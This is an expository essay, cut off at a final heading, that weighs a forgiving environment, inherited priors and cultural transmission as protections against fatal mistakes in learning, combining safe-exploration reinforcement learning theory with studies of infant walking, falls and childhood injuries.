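# Whether safe human learning depends on a forgiving world that AI will not share

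## The question and the terms it needs

A toddler learns to walk partly by falling over, many times a day for months. Some other things a child might want to know can't be learned this way. In their machine learning paper *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the matter and that, if he could fly, he was always losing out by being cautious.

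People learn a great deal from mistakes, yet most of them survive childhood. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes this as a puzzle, because learning from experience means making mistakes and some mistakes end all further learning. What keeps people from making mistakes they could never recover from? And what happens to that protection when a learner's possible actions include some that could ruin a civilization, as the actions of advanced AI might?

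Three main candidates could explain what protects people as they learn. The first is a forgiving world, meaning surroundings in which nearly all of a learner's likely mistakes do little harm and leave room to recover. The second is a set of inherited priors, the expectations and fears that evolution gives people before they have any experience. The third is cultural transmission, in which people pick up knowledge and habits from each other by watching, copying and being taught, as when a child is told which mushroom is deadly.

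These are compatible, and the dispute is over how much each contributes. The proportions matter for the second part of the question. Protection that depends on mistakes doing little harm disappears when mistakes become serious, but a timely warning could still work if someone has one to pass on.

### Learning by trying

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can work out what to do from rewards and punishments. When a girl learns to ride a bicycle, she is the learner, which computer scientists usually call the "agent". At each moment she is in some state, which covers everything that affects what happens next, including her speed, the lean of the bicycle, the slope and the lorry at the junction. She takes an action, such as braking or steering left. She then enters a new state and receives a reward, a number for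 how well that moment went, which is negative if she scrapes a knee. Her policy is the rule that links each state to an action, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

The sum usually gives later rewards less weight. In the standard form that Mahajan and Seymour set out, the learner tries to maximize

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This small technical choice has a large effect on how bad a permanent loss looks. One point per step for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ) points today, so a learner with γ = 0.99 counts the loss of that whole future as 100 points. With γ = 0.5 the same loss counts as 2, and a slightly better afternoon would make up for it.

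Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known, in order to learn from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems, describes these as actions that don't look ideal on present information but help the learner find out about its surroundings. The girl needs some of this, because if she only repeats the best thing she already knows, she will stay on the flat path behind the house. But two of the methods simple algorithms use to explore take no account of danger. One common method picks an action at random every so often. Another treats any untried action as excellent until experience shows otherwise. On a bicycle, the random method would mean jerking the handlebars now and then to see what happens, and the optimistic one would mean expecting every road she hasn't ridden, including motorways, to be excellent.

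Sensible exploration is possible, but it takes some prior knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to tell which is safer. A prior here means what a learner expects or avoids before it has any experience of its own. A learner with no prior has no reason to prefer the book.

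### Mistakes with no way back

An irreversible mistake is an action after which the learner can never regain the prospects it had before. The definition refers to prospects because almost everything is irreversible in the literal sense. Nobody can unbreak a cup, but a family with a broken cup has nearly the same future it had that morning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls an irreparable error a catastrophe and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later.

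Such a mistake can leave the learner in a trap, a set of states that offers poor reward and that the learner cannot leave. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a very simple example. A learner earns 1 point per step while it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to another state and earns 0 for ever, whatever it does afterwards. By contrast, a learner that makes an ordinary mistake might lose 50 points once. After a thousand steps, its average loss is 0.05 points per step, and that average keeps shrinking towards zero. A learner in the trap has lost about a thousand points after a thousand steps, and it loses another point with every further step. Kosoy defines a trap by this steady growth in regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with a reference policy that started from the same state.

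Death is the obvious trap, but there are milder ones, and entering them needn't feel bad. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, mention that skiers take care not to go down into a valley with no lift to bring them back up. The run down may be the best of the day, so a skier who judged slopes only by the pleasure of the descent wouldn't discover that there was no lift until they reached the bottom.

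A reset returns the learner to its starting state after a failure. A video game restarts the level when the player's character dies, and a simulator does the same for a robot helicopter that has just hit the ground. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning also relies on resets, dividing time into "episodes" with a fresh start after each. Kosoy describes a subtler version without a fresh start, which compares the learner in each episode with the best it could have done from wherever the earlier episodes left it. If it fell into a trap in episode 3, being in the trap doesn't count against it in episode 4. Kosoy objects that most methods with proven guarantees therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that a large number of fatal mistakes during training is acceptable. These assumptions may be fine for a game, but they are hard to accept for surgery or a spacecraft unless a simulator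 can reproduce all the relevant detail.

The other standard approach is to assume ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if a learner can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this informally as the condition that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Because such an environment has no traps, a learner can try everything and still do well in the long run.

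"Ergodic" has a second meaning, which regularly causes confusion. In this sense, a process is ergodic when the average over one very long life matches the average over many separate lives at a single moment. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure of this with a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step on the way. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always goes through the crowd has a little over a one-in-three chance of surviving 100 trips. Its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points, a total that a robot taking the safe route passes on its 112th trip.

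Both meanings apply to the robot, since destruction is a state it cannot leave, but one can apply without the other. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, a gambler stakes everything on repeated coin tosses, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. The average wealth across all possible gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, while almost every individual gambler's wealth drifts towards zero. No single toss wipes out the gambler, and a long enough lucky streak could always restore the money. Writers on safe exploration, including Moldovan and Abbeel as well as Cohen and colleagues, generally use the first meaning, which concerns whether there is a way back.

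Human life is not ergodic in that sense, because people die, but it might still be forgiving. In an ergodic world, a learner can recover from every mistake, however unlikely the mistake, but there is no limit on how long or painful the recovery is. A world where every error led to forty years of misery could be ergodic. A forgiving world can contain traps, even many of them, so long as the learner is unlikely to fall into one and its usual mistakes do little harm. So the example of the child trying to fly from a rooftop doesn't refute the claim that children live in a forgiving world, but evidence that children regularly try such things when nobody and nothing stops them would.

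### Forgiving for whom, irreversible for whom

Whether a place is "forgiving" depends on the learner as well as the surroundings. An ordinary living room with a high window latch is safe for a baby who can crawl but not stand, even though the baby pulls at things, tips over, and tries to eat the carpet. The same room is unsafe for a four-year-old with the baby's judgment, who could climb on a chair and open the window. It is also unsafe for a machine with an adult's strength and a baby's habit of trying everything, which could go through the glass or pull the gas heater off the wall.

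Some of the engineering literature makes the same point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) might explore freely high above the ground, where there is time to rescue it from a bad maneuver. The same maneuver close to the ground could destroy it. The paper also warns that sophisticated exploration may do more harm than random exploration, because consistently following a bad plan can take a learner much further into danger than acting at random. On this view, greater ability can make the same surroundings less forgiving. Simply fencing off the dangerous places doesn't help either. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there, and they conclude that safety has to be a property of whole policies.

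The other half of the pairing is who cannot recover. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that learn without constant supervision, and it counts a state as irreversible if the robot needs outside help to get out of it. Its example is a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. The arm alone cannot continue the task, but if a graduate student is there to pick the object up, the mistake is only a nuisance for the two of them together. Whether a mistake is irreversible therefore depends on what one counts as part of the learner and on who else is there to help.

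For people, it helps to draw that boundary at four different sizes:

- **A person.** A forager eats a deadly mushroom. The forager cannot recover, but the companions can, and they now know about the mushroom.
- **A family line.** The forager dies without children, and so does everyone else with the same careless appetite. Those lines end. Other lines continue, and the population that remains is a little more cautious by inheritance.
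- **A group.** The whole band eats from one pot. Whatever its members knew goes with them, including what they had just found out about mushrooms. A neighbouring band may work out what happened, or may not.
- **A civilization.** The mistake leads to extinction or a permanent collapse, and no outside group remains to recover or to learn from it.

A loss of any size is final for those who suffer it, but all except the largest leave survivors. Inherited caution and cultural knowledge can both build up from other people's fatal mistakes, as long as someone survives to carry the lesson.

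### Where the question came from

AI researchers first saw the problem as one of breakable equipment. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel observed that their colleagues tended to present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well. People, they noted, are more careful. A novice with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it straight back down, and for some time stays low enough to land it safely by cutting the power.

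Four years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among its open problems, while noting that it was arguably the most studied of them. Engineers could often rely on hard-coded rules, such as an override that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. According to the paper, they would probably not work for a system running a power grid, where the possible failures are too many to list. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues still found that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that a learner can recover from any error.

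Researchers on AI safety forums then applied the question to humans, who are generally intelligent and learn without resets. A theory of learning that needs resets (or a world without traps) therefore seems to leave out something that humans have. In a forum post, *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy recalls a debate over whether to define intelligence by regret that shrinks with experience or by Bayes-optimality, which means doing as well as possible on average given one's prior. The regret standard becomes problematic once traps are possible. Bayes-optimality remains well defined, but avoiding traps then depends entirely on the prior, and where a good prior comes from still has to be explained. A child can get one from its parents, who got theirs from their own parents and from evolution. Humanity as a whole had no parent to warn it. One speculative answer from the same forum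 discussions was that humanity has so far lived in a place where it is hard for any one person or small group to drag everybody into a trap.

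## Why trial and error alone cannot avoid irreversible mistakes

Imagine a learner with none of the three protections. Its mistakes can kill it, it has no inherited fears, and nobody warns it of anything, so all it can do is try things. If each new action has a chance p of being fatal, the learner's chance of surviving n new actions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A learner that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of death (p = 0.001) 1,000 times has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving. After 5,000 such actions, the chance is under 1 percent. A toddler who tried ten new things a day would reach 1,000 in a little over three months. For the toddler to have a 99 percent chance of surviving all 1,000, the risk of death from each would have to be about one in 100,000.

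The arithmetic changes very little when some actions are more dangerous than others. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each step by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far, and multiply the scores to get the overall chance. So a learner that takes thousands of small risks is likely to avoid catastrophe only if those risks shrink fast enough for their total to stay small.

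Experience can reduce some risks. A child who burns a finger on the stove is less likely to touch it again. But people can't learn from a mistake that kills them, and surviving a risk gives them only limited information about its size. As Plaut and colleagues point out, a learner in the real world sees only whether a catastrophe happened, never how probable it was. Someone who runs a one-in-a-thousand risk 500 times has about a 61 percent chance of coming through unharmed, with the same record as someone who was never in danger.

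Near misses can help a learner avoid irreversible mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues mention that serious but not fatal food poisoning may make a person more careful about food, though their model leaves this kind of learning out. Learning this way requires the danger to have a milder form that the learner meets first, as spoiled food often does and a high-voltage cable does not.

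### Measuring the loss

To judge a learner, researchers usually calculate its regret. Over T steps,

regret(T) = expected total reward of the reference policy − expected total reward of the learner

where both start from the same state. The reference is usually the best possible policy, although Plaut and colleagues use a mentor who may be imperfect. A learner passes the usual test if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like the square root of T, for example, the learner has lost about 1,000 points after a million steps, or a thousandth of a point per step. Because both policies start from the same state, falling into a trap counts against the learner in full.

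A learner can have a low average loss and still make a fatal mistake. Suppose it is safe on 999,999 steps and certain to die on one. If its reward on each step is its chance of surviving that step, its average loss is one millionth, but its chance of surviving all million steps is zero. The 2024 paper therefore sets a stricter target than usual, requiring the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero as the number of steps grows.

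### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that a learner cannot keep its regret low without some further assumption, however clever it is. The learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot observe anything beforehand that would help it tell which is which.

A learner faces two identical doors, with 1 point per step behind one and 0 behind the other. It uses the first of its T steps to choose, so T − 1 remain. Whatever its strategy, it picks the left door with some probability q.

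- If Heaven is on the left, its expected regret is (1 − q)(T − 1).
- If Heaven is on the right, its expected regret is q(T − 1).

These two numbers add up to T − 1, so at least one of them must be (T − 1)/2 or more. Every strategy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the horizon, not counting the step spent choosing. Over 1,000 steps, that is 499.5 points. Tossing a coin achieves exactly this figure, and no strategy beats it because the evidence that would help arrives only after the choice. Kosoy makes the same argument with two mirror-image environments, with the safe action and the trap swapped. Any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

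The learner could avoid Hell by leaving both doors shut, but it would also give up Heaven. If it collects half a point per step in the corridor, its regret is still half the horizon. Regret is arguably the wrong measure here, since missing Heaven isn't nearly as bad as going to Hell, and most people would happily stay in the corridor. But in practice, the safe option seldom stays safe forever. A forager who refuses all unfamiliar food will do well until the familiar food runs out.

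In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies a learner with no mentor that may decline to act. In each round, it sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. An algorithm that acts in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. Abstaining at first isn't enough if every input is very different from anything familiar, because the learner has no safe way to find out when acting would give a positive reward. In that case, its regret cannot grow more slowly than time.

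The same paper also has a more hopeful result, which is that a learner that is cautious about unfamiliar inputs can succeed if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Plaut warns that this guarantee weakens exponentially as inputs take more dimensions to describe, so it is most meaningful for simple problems. Abstaining seems to work best for a learner that is already familiar with some inputs and can expand that range a little at a time.

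### A learner that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues find that even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker standard than low regret, is enough to ruin a learner.

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is in. More precisely, the gap in value between its policy and the best policy from that position must shrink to zero with probability 1, where "value" means discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard if it does as well as anyone could from there. But the agent must meet the standard in every computable environment, meaning every world whose behavior a computer program could generate. In one such world, pulling a lever does nothing the first forty times and leads to lasting high reward on the forty-first.

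The argument also needs Cohen and colleagues' "No Heaven" assumption about the agent's actual environment. It rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards from then on. The agent may still get a perfect reward now and then, even infinitely often, but it can't reach a state so good that there is nothing left to look for.

From here the argument takes two steps.

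**An asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often.** Suppose the agent has pulled the lever forty times, nothing has happened, and it never pulls it again. Its experience fits the real world and the strange world equally well, since the two differ only in what happens on the forty-first pull. The agent can't tell them apart, so it behaves identically in both. But in the strange world it keeps passing up paradise, and by the No Heaven assumption what it gets instead is noticeably worse. Its gap from the best policy there never closes, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of pulls, and to whole plans as well as single actions. The agent must carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often from every recognizable situation that keeps coming up.

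**The agent will eventually try something that destroys it.** Suppose some situation keeps recurring in which some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε > 0. The agent will carry out that plan again and again. By the survival formula from the start of this section, its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. This bound falls towards zero as N grows without limit, so the agent's chance of surviving for ever is zero.

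The full conclusion is that, with probability 1, either the agent gets destroyed or its destruction stops being possible. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" in the second case. The word would be silly for a chess program, which could never destroy itself in the first place, but it makes more sense for an agent with real powers. For example, an autopilot that has no way to crash the plane has probably lost control of it.

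The proof applies to any event the agent could bring about, not only its own destruction. For example, an agent of this kind would eventually cause a city to lose its water supply for good, unless it became unable to.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small test on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that imposed a large, permanent penalty. They used approximate versions of three agents that theorists had already proved asymptotically optimal. All three explored until they fell into traps. Another agent, which left exploration to a guide who knew where the traps were, did better.

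### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent might survive. If the fatal plan works one time in a million and the agent tries it once every million steps, the agent will last about a trillion steps on average, or roughly 32,000 years at one step per second. The theorem is therefore of little help to an engineer who needs to know whether a robot will last ten years.

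"Incapacitated" also covers more than the word suggests, including agents that have not necessarily lost anything they value. Destruction counts as possible only if some recognizable situation continues to carry at least a fixed chance of it. An agent therefore counts as incapacitated if its surroundings have become harmless because somebody has filled in all the holes, or if it still faces dangers but the risk they carry keeps shrinking towards zero.

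The theorem's biggest limit is that it applies only to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world. People have no such guarantee, and most never try some actions, such as eating garden chemicals, to find out what would happen. At one point Cohen and colleagues describe their results as applying to any agent that picks actions, observes rewards and can't rule out any computable environment in advance. That seems too broad, because AIXI, which their own paper discusses, fits this description but isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't cover it. AIXI is an idealized agent that gives every computable world some prior probability and takes whatever actions have the highest expected reward, and it may at some point decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk.

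In a forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concluded that exploration isn't safe, so an agent should have a person or some other trusted party do it instead. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that endless exploration is unsafe. It leaves open whether a learner could explore for a while and then be right to stop.

### A learner that knows when to stop

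Cohen and colleagues give a worked example of such a learner. A machine has a white button and a red one. The white button gives half a point every time. The red button gives nothing until some unknown moment, after which it gives a full point every time, but that moment may never come.

The agent's prior assigns a probability of one half to the red button never working and one quarter to it working from the start. The remaining quarter is spread across all later starting times, with less for each later time. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that half a point per step forever is worth 0.5.

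If the agent never touches the red button, it gets 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the red button once at the very beginning. With probability one quarter the button works, and the agent collects a full point per step for ever, which is worth 1. Otherwise it wastes one step and goes back to white, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Altogether,

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

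Now suppose that the agent presses the red button at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting time up to 100. The chance that the button will ever work is down to 1 in 103. Even if one generously assumes that a button which will ever work is going to work on the very next press, another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent should go back to the white button and stay there. If the red button starts working at step 1,000, the agent will never know, and it will collect half of what it could have had. This is a failure by the standard of asymptotic optimality, but it is the right decision given what the agent believes, because the chance of success is too small to justify the presses needed to find out.

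When the agent stops pressing depends on its discount factor. At 0.9, another press is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than 1 in 11. At 0.99, the threshold drops to about 1 in 101. A more patient agent gives more weight to both permanent losses and permanent discoveries, so patience alone doesn't make it cautious.

In this example, a failed press loses the agent only one step. Suppose instead that a failed press were fatal and left the agent with 0 forever. Pressing would then be worth the chance of success, so the agent should press only if it thinks success is more likely than not. An agent whose prior gives the red button a 60 percent chance of leading to paradise will press it. If the button is deadly, the agent dies on its first move even though it calculated correctly. An agent whose prior put the chance below 50 percent would have lived, and only because of its prior,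 since neither agent had any experience to go on.

The Bayesian agent's safety therefore depends on what it believed before it started. Kosoy doesn't think it unreasonable to require prior knowledge, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do. The hard part is getting that knowledge into the machine, since much of it is complex, partly intuitive and difficult to write down.

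### Three ways to rescue the theory

Theorists have proved that learners can succeed, but only by assuming something that avoids the Heaven or Hell problem. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three kinds: that the learner can recover from every error, that it has enough prior knowledge to avoid the fatal ones, or that it can get outside help. These correspond fairly well to the three candidates for what keeps people safe: recoverable errors to a forgiving world, prior knowledge to inherited caution, and outside help to cultural transmission. The comparison is useful because it identifies what each human mechanism supplies that trial and error can't, although the match is loose in several places.

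The theorist needs every error to be recoverable, or a reset after each failure, whereas a forgiving world only has to make a child's likely errors recoverable. Even the child's world may not be forgiving by nature. Cohen and colleagues observe at the end of their paper that parents spend years trying to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. They hope that by the end of those years the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. In the theorist's scheme, the parents are giving outside help by making the child's world forgiving.

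The theory often assumes very good prior knowledge. Some of the papers that Plaut and colleagues review assume that the learner knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe. Others assume that it knows one completely safe policy and also gets periodic resets. Nobody is born with knowledge that good, since an inherited fear is a rough guess and may be about a world that no longer exists. Outside help can also become prior knowledge. When a mother tells her son that a mushroom is deadly, she is giving him outside help. When he avoids the mushroom a year later, he is relying on prior knowledge, which a Bayesian would treat the same as a fear he was born with.

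Outside help is where the theory fits human learning least well. In the theory, the learner typically notices that it is in an unfamiliar situation, asks a mentor what to do, and gets an answer that applies to exactly that situation. People sometimes do this, but much of what they learn from others comes unasked and long before they need it, and some of it is wrong. The theory's mentor is quite realistic in one respect. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize it as dangerous. A learner who follows such a mentor is protected even though neither could explain why.

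People also work out some dangers by reasoning. Someone who understands electricity will leave a fallen cable alone without having seen an electrocution. In the three-way scheme this would have to count as prior knowledge, although the person started with a general understanding of electricity and inferred from it that the cable was dangerous.

Finally, the theorists can assume the mentor's knowledge, but a human mentor had to learn it somehow. Some knowledge of poisonous mushrooms presumably came from seeing what happened to people who ate them.

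## How bodies, surroundings and caregivers keep children's mistakes cheap

Infants learn to walk almost purely by trial and error, because nobody can explain balance to them. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. Six hours a day at that rate would mean about 14,000 steps and 102 falls.

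Earlier research on walking had mostly looked at steady steps along a straight, even path, but babies don't walk that way. One of the researchers told Popular Science that a baby on the way somewhere may stop to pick lint off the carpet. So the team let infants play, one at a time, in a laboratory playroom with toys, stairs and a small slide, while a caregiver stayed in the room. They filmed more than 130 infants there and another 15 at home, according to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*. New walkers covered ground faster than experienced crawlers but fell about as often, and they fell less with practice.

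Researchers from the same laboratory later studied what happened after 563 falls by 138 infants. The infants fussed after only 4 percent of the falls, and caregivers showed concern after 8 percent. The infants were playing again within seconds. They moved around as much as before and didn't avoid the objects or places where they had fallen. Parents of about a third of the infants recalled an earlier notable fall, and 2 percent of the infants had needed medical attention.

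Infants can learn from falling. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants repeatedly fell into a clearly marked foam pit. They began to hesitate at the edge, touch the foam first, and go around it or find another way across. But most everyday falls happen because an infant's legs give way or it trips over its own feet. This could happen anywhere, so an infant that avoided the surfaces it fell on would soon have nowhere to walk.

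Ossmy and colleagues report that 0.0003 percent of infants die from falls, or 3 in a million. An infant who fell 102 times a day for a year would fall about 37,000 times. If the death rate covers roughly a year, the chance that any one fall is fatal is about one in 12 billion. This is far below the risk of about one in 100,000 per new action that the toddler in the previous section could tolerate. It probably still overstates the danger of toppling over on the floor, because serious injuries come mainly from falls from balconies, stairs and other heights.

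### Why falling does so little damage

The energy a body has to absorb when it falls from standing depends mostly on its mass (m), the strength of gravity (g) and how far its center of mass drops (h):

energy = m × g × h

A fall that lowers a 70-kilogram adult's center of mass by 90 centimeters releases about 620 joules. A fall that lowers a 10-kilogram toddler's by 35 centimeters releases about 34 joules, or about one-eighteenth as much. These are round numbers for illustration, but Ossmy and colleagues give the same ratio when they compare a real infant's fall with that of an imaginary infant of adult size walking at adult speed.

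The ratio somewhat overstates the infant's safety, because a small body also has less bone and muscle to absorb the energy. Per kilogram of body weight, the adult in this example absorbs only about 2.6 times as much energy as the toddler. The way infants fall partly makes up for this. They take quick steps to stay upright, grab at furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands. They mostly land on their hands, legs or bottoms, and if the head or chest hits the floor, other parts of the body have usually taken most of the impact first. Body fat absorbs some of the rest, and infants' bones bend more easily than adults' do.

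The infant's own body is part of what makes the world forgiving, because being small and padded makes mistakes less harmful. Evolution supplied that body, but its size and padding aren't a prior in the sense used here, because they don't give the infant any expectation about what is dangerous. The protection fades as the child grows. A ten-year-old who fell as often as a one-year-old would get hurt much more.

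### Whether cheap mistakes help learning

Infants' falls might be harmless without being useful, and infants might learn faster if falling hurt more. A proper test would have to let the same infant learn to walk twice, once with painful falls and once without. Ossmy and colleagues did something similar with a simulated two-legged robot, 57 centimeters tall and weighing 4.5 kilograms.

The researchers sorted 75 infants into five groups by how they moved around during free play, then joined pieces of the infants' paths into a one-hour training route for each group. The robot earned points for the distance it covered toward each destination on its route and lost points when it fell. Over the hour, it adjusted 24 settings of its gait, including the length of its steps and how high it lifted its feet. The penalty for falling was set at zero, half the standard penalty, the standard penalty, twice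 the standard or 100 times the standard. After training, the robot spent an hour walking either the same route or one of the other four. The researchers ran every combination of training route, penalty and test route 100 times, for a total of 12,500 runs.

The robots that trained with no penalty for falling walked farthest on both familiar and unfamiliar routes, and those that trained with the largest penalty walked the shortest distance. Ossmy and colleagues also scored how well each robot walked, including the standard penalty for any falls during the test. The robots that trained with no penalty improved most on this score too, so they did best even when falls counted against them. Lower penalties generally helped more on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones, which suggests that they are especially useful for learning a skill that has to work in new places.

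The effect is statistically clear but small. Ossmy and colleagues report test statistics instead of standardized effect sizes, but one can calculate an effect size from them. For distance on the familiar routes, the statistic is F = 8.63, with 4 and 2,475 degrees of freedom, so the share of the variation that the penalty explains, leaving aside differences between training routes, is

(4 × 8.63) / (4 × 8.63 + 2,475) ≈ 0.014

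or about 1.4 percent. For the walking score it is about 0.7 percent. With 2,500 runs on familiar routes, even a small difference shows up clearly. The experiment supports the claim that harsh penalties aren't needed for learning to walk, and that they get in the way a little. It doesn't show that low penalties are the main reason infants learn to walk so well.

The robot and the infant may also benefit for different reasons. Ossmy and colleagues suggest that a low penalty keeps infants motivated to practice. That may well be right, but it can't explain the robot's results, because the robot had the same hour-long route to practice on whatever the penalty was. More likely, a large penalty steered the robot away from ways of walking that were unsteady at first but would have worked well after some adjustment. Even with no penalty, the robot earned fewer points when it fell, because it stopped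 getting closer to its destination.

### The penalty a learner feels and the damage it suffers

Ossmy and colleagues changed how many points the simulated robot lost for a fall, but the robot could not break, so no fall left it less able to walk.

In reinforcement learning terms, a felt penalty is a negative reward, while damage is a change of state that leaves the learner with worse prospects. A learner can have one without the other. If a real robot whose hip joint cracks once in every thousand falls were given the zero-penalty training, it would learn nothing from the first 999 falls that made it more careful, and the next one might end its training. A learner can also feel a penalty without being damaged. Someone practicing a foreign language may find a mistake in front of native speakers excruciating, although it does them no harm. Ossmy and colleagues mention second languages as a skill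 that social penalties can make harder to learn.

Feeling little pain from mistakes is good for a learner only where the mistakes also do little damage. An infant's falls on a living room floor hurt little and do little damage. A fall from the top of a staircase could do far more, but hundreds of painless falls on the carpet have given the infant little reason to expect that. Something else has to protect the infant there, such as a wariness of drop-offs, a parent or a gate.

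Adults also explore freely when mistakes do little harm. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing games from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The researchers analyzed 144 completed games by 64 people and counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or an intermediate goal. Players recovered from 916 of these, or 91 percent. They also corrected all but two of their 136 slips, such as clicking just outside a button. When players did something to gain information, about 41 percent of the time they had no particular theory to test and just wanted to see what would happen.

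The games made recovery easy, since players could restart a level and, in some games, undo a move. Liu and colleagues also left out every game that a player gave up on or didn't finish in time, so all the failures in their data come from games that ended in success. They applied the same analysis to successful runs by AI agents built on large language models, which recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts, or 89 percent. This is close to the 91 percent for people, which suggests that the recovery rate has more to do with the games, and with counting only successes, than with anything special about people. The study is good evidence of how people behave when they can reset, but it doesn't show that they could recover from as many of their mistakes at work or on a mountain.

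### How adults make a child's world forgiving

A child can't start over after a serious accident, so adults remove many dangers in advance. They put a gate across the stairs, so the child can't climb them and doesn't need to understand the danger. They lock medicines away and put guards around fires. They also choose where the child plays and stay close enough to step in. Even the infants in the walking studies played in a room that researchers had prepared, with a caregiver present, so their harmless falls are weaker evidence about what happens when infants fall elsewhere.

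Young children fall even when a parent is with them. Culasso, Porta and colleagues (2022), in *Unintentional injuries and potential determinants of falls in young children*, followed about 3,000 Italian children from birth. In each of the first two years, about a fifth of the children fell from a bed, chair or other raised surface. Parents were with the child in 92 percent of the first-year falls. That figure can't show how well supervision works, because parents are with their babies most of the time anyway and the falls they prevent don't appear in the data. More than 70 percent of the falls in each year needed no treatment.

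More than half of the falls in the first year were from beds, and some others were from changing tables or out of someone's arms. Few of these babies can have climbed up by themselves. An adult had usually put them at that height, so even when a baby rolled off, the accident was at least partly the adult's mistake.

If caregivers make a child's world safer, children should have more accidents when their caregivers are struggling. Culasso and colleagues found that, at any given age, children whose mothers reported high psychological distress were about 50 percent more likely to have a first fall from a raised surface than children whose mothers felt well. Children with sleeping problems were also at higher risk, perhaps because their parents were exhausted. But the evidence about distress is weaker than it looks, because the mothers answered those questions when their child was a year old,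 after many of the falls had happened, and a bad fall might itself make a mother distressed. Culasso and colleagues also mention a British study in a deprived area that found no link between mothers' depressive symptoms and their use of safety measures such as stair gates and window locks.

Hospital records give a better idea of how severe children's accidents get. Groß, Schauß and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years*, reviewed 30 years of records from a trauma department in Vienna, covering 29,574 children under two. Falls caused 78 percent of the injuries. Only 0.8 percent of injuries led to surgery, but some of the damage was permanent, since 32 of the wounds that needed surgery were amputations. Three children had a ruptured liver, spleen or aorta, and injuries of this kind came only from traffic accidents or falls from a great height,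 such as from an upper floor of a building. Most children whose falls seemed harmless wouldn't have gone to hospital, so the typical fall is milder than these records suggest. The records may also leave out children who died at the scene.

More than two-thirds of the Vienna patients were in their second year of life. Groß and colleagues put this down to growing mobility, as one-year-olds can get to more dangerous places but still can't recognize danger. So adults have to keep changing the home as the child grows. Adults can also be too protective, and Groß and colleagues note that prevention has to leave children enough freedom to develop physical skills and a sense of risk. A child who has never been allowed to climb anything may be clumsy when they climb a wall a year later.

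### What the death rates show

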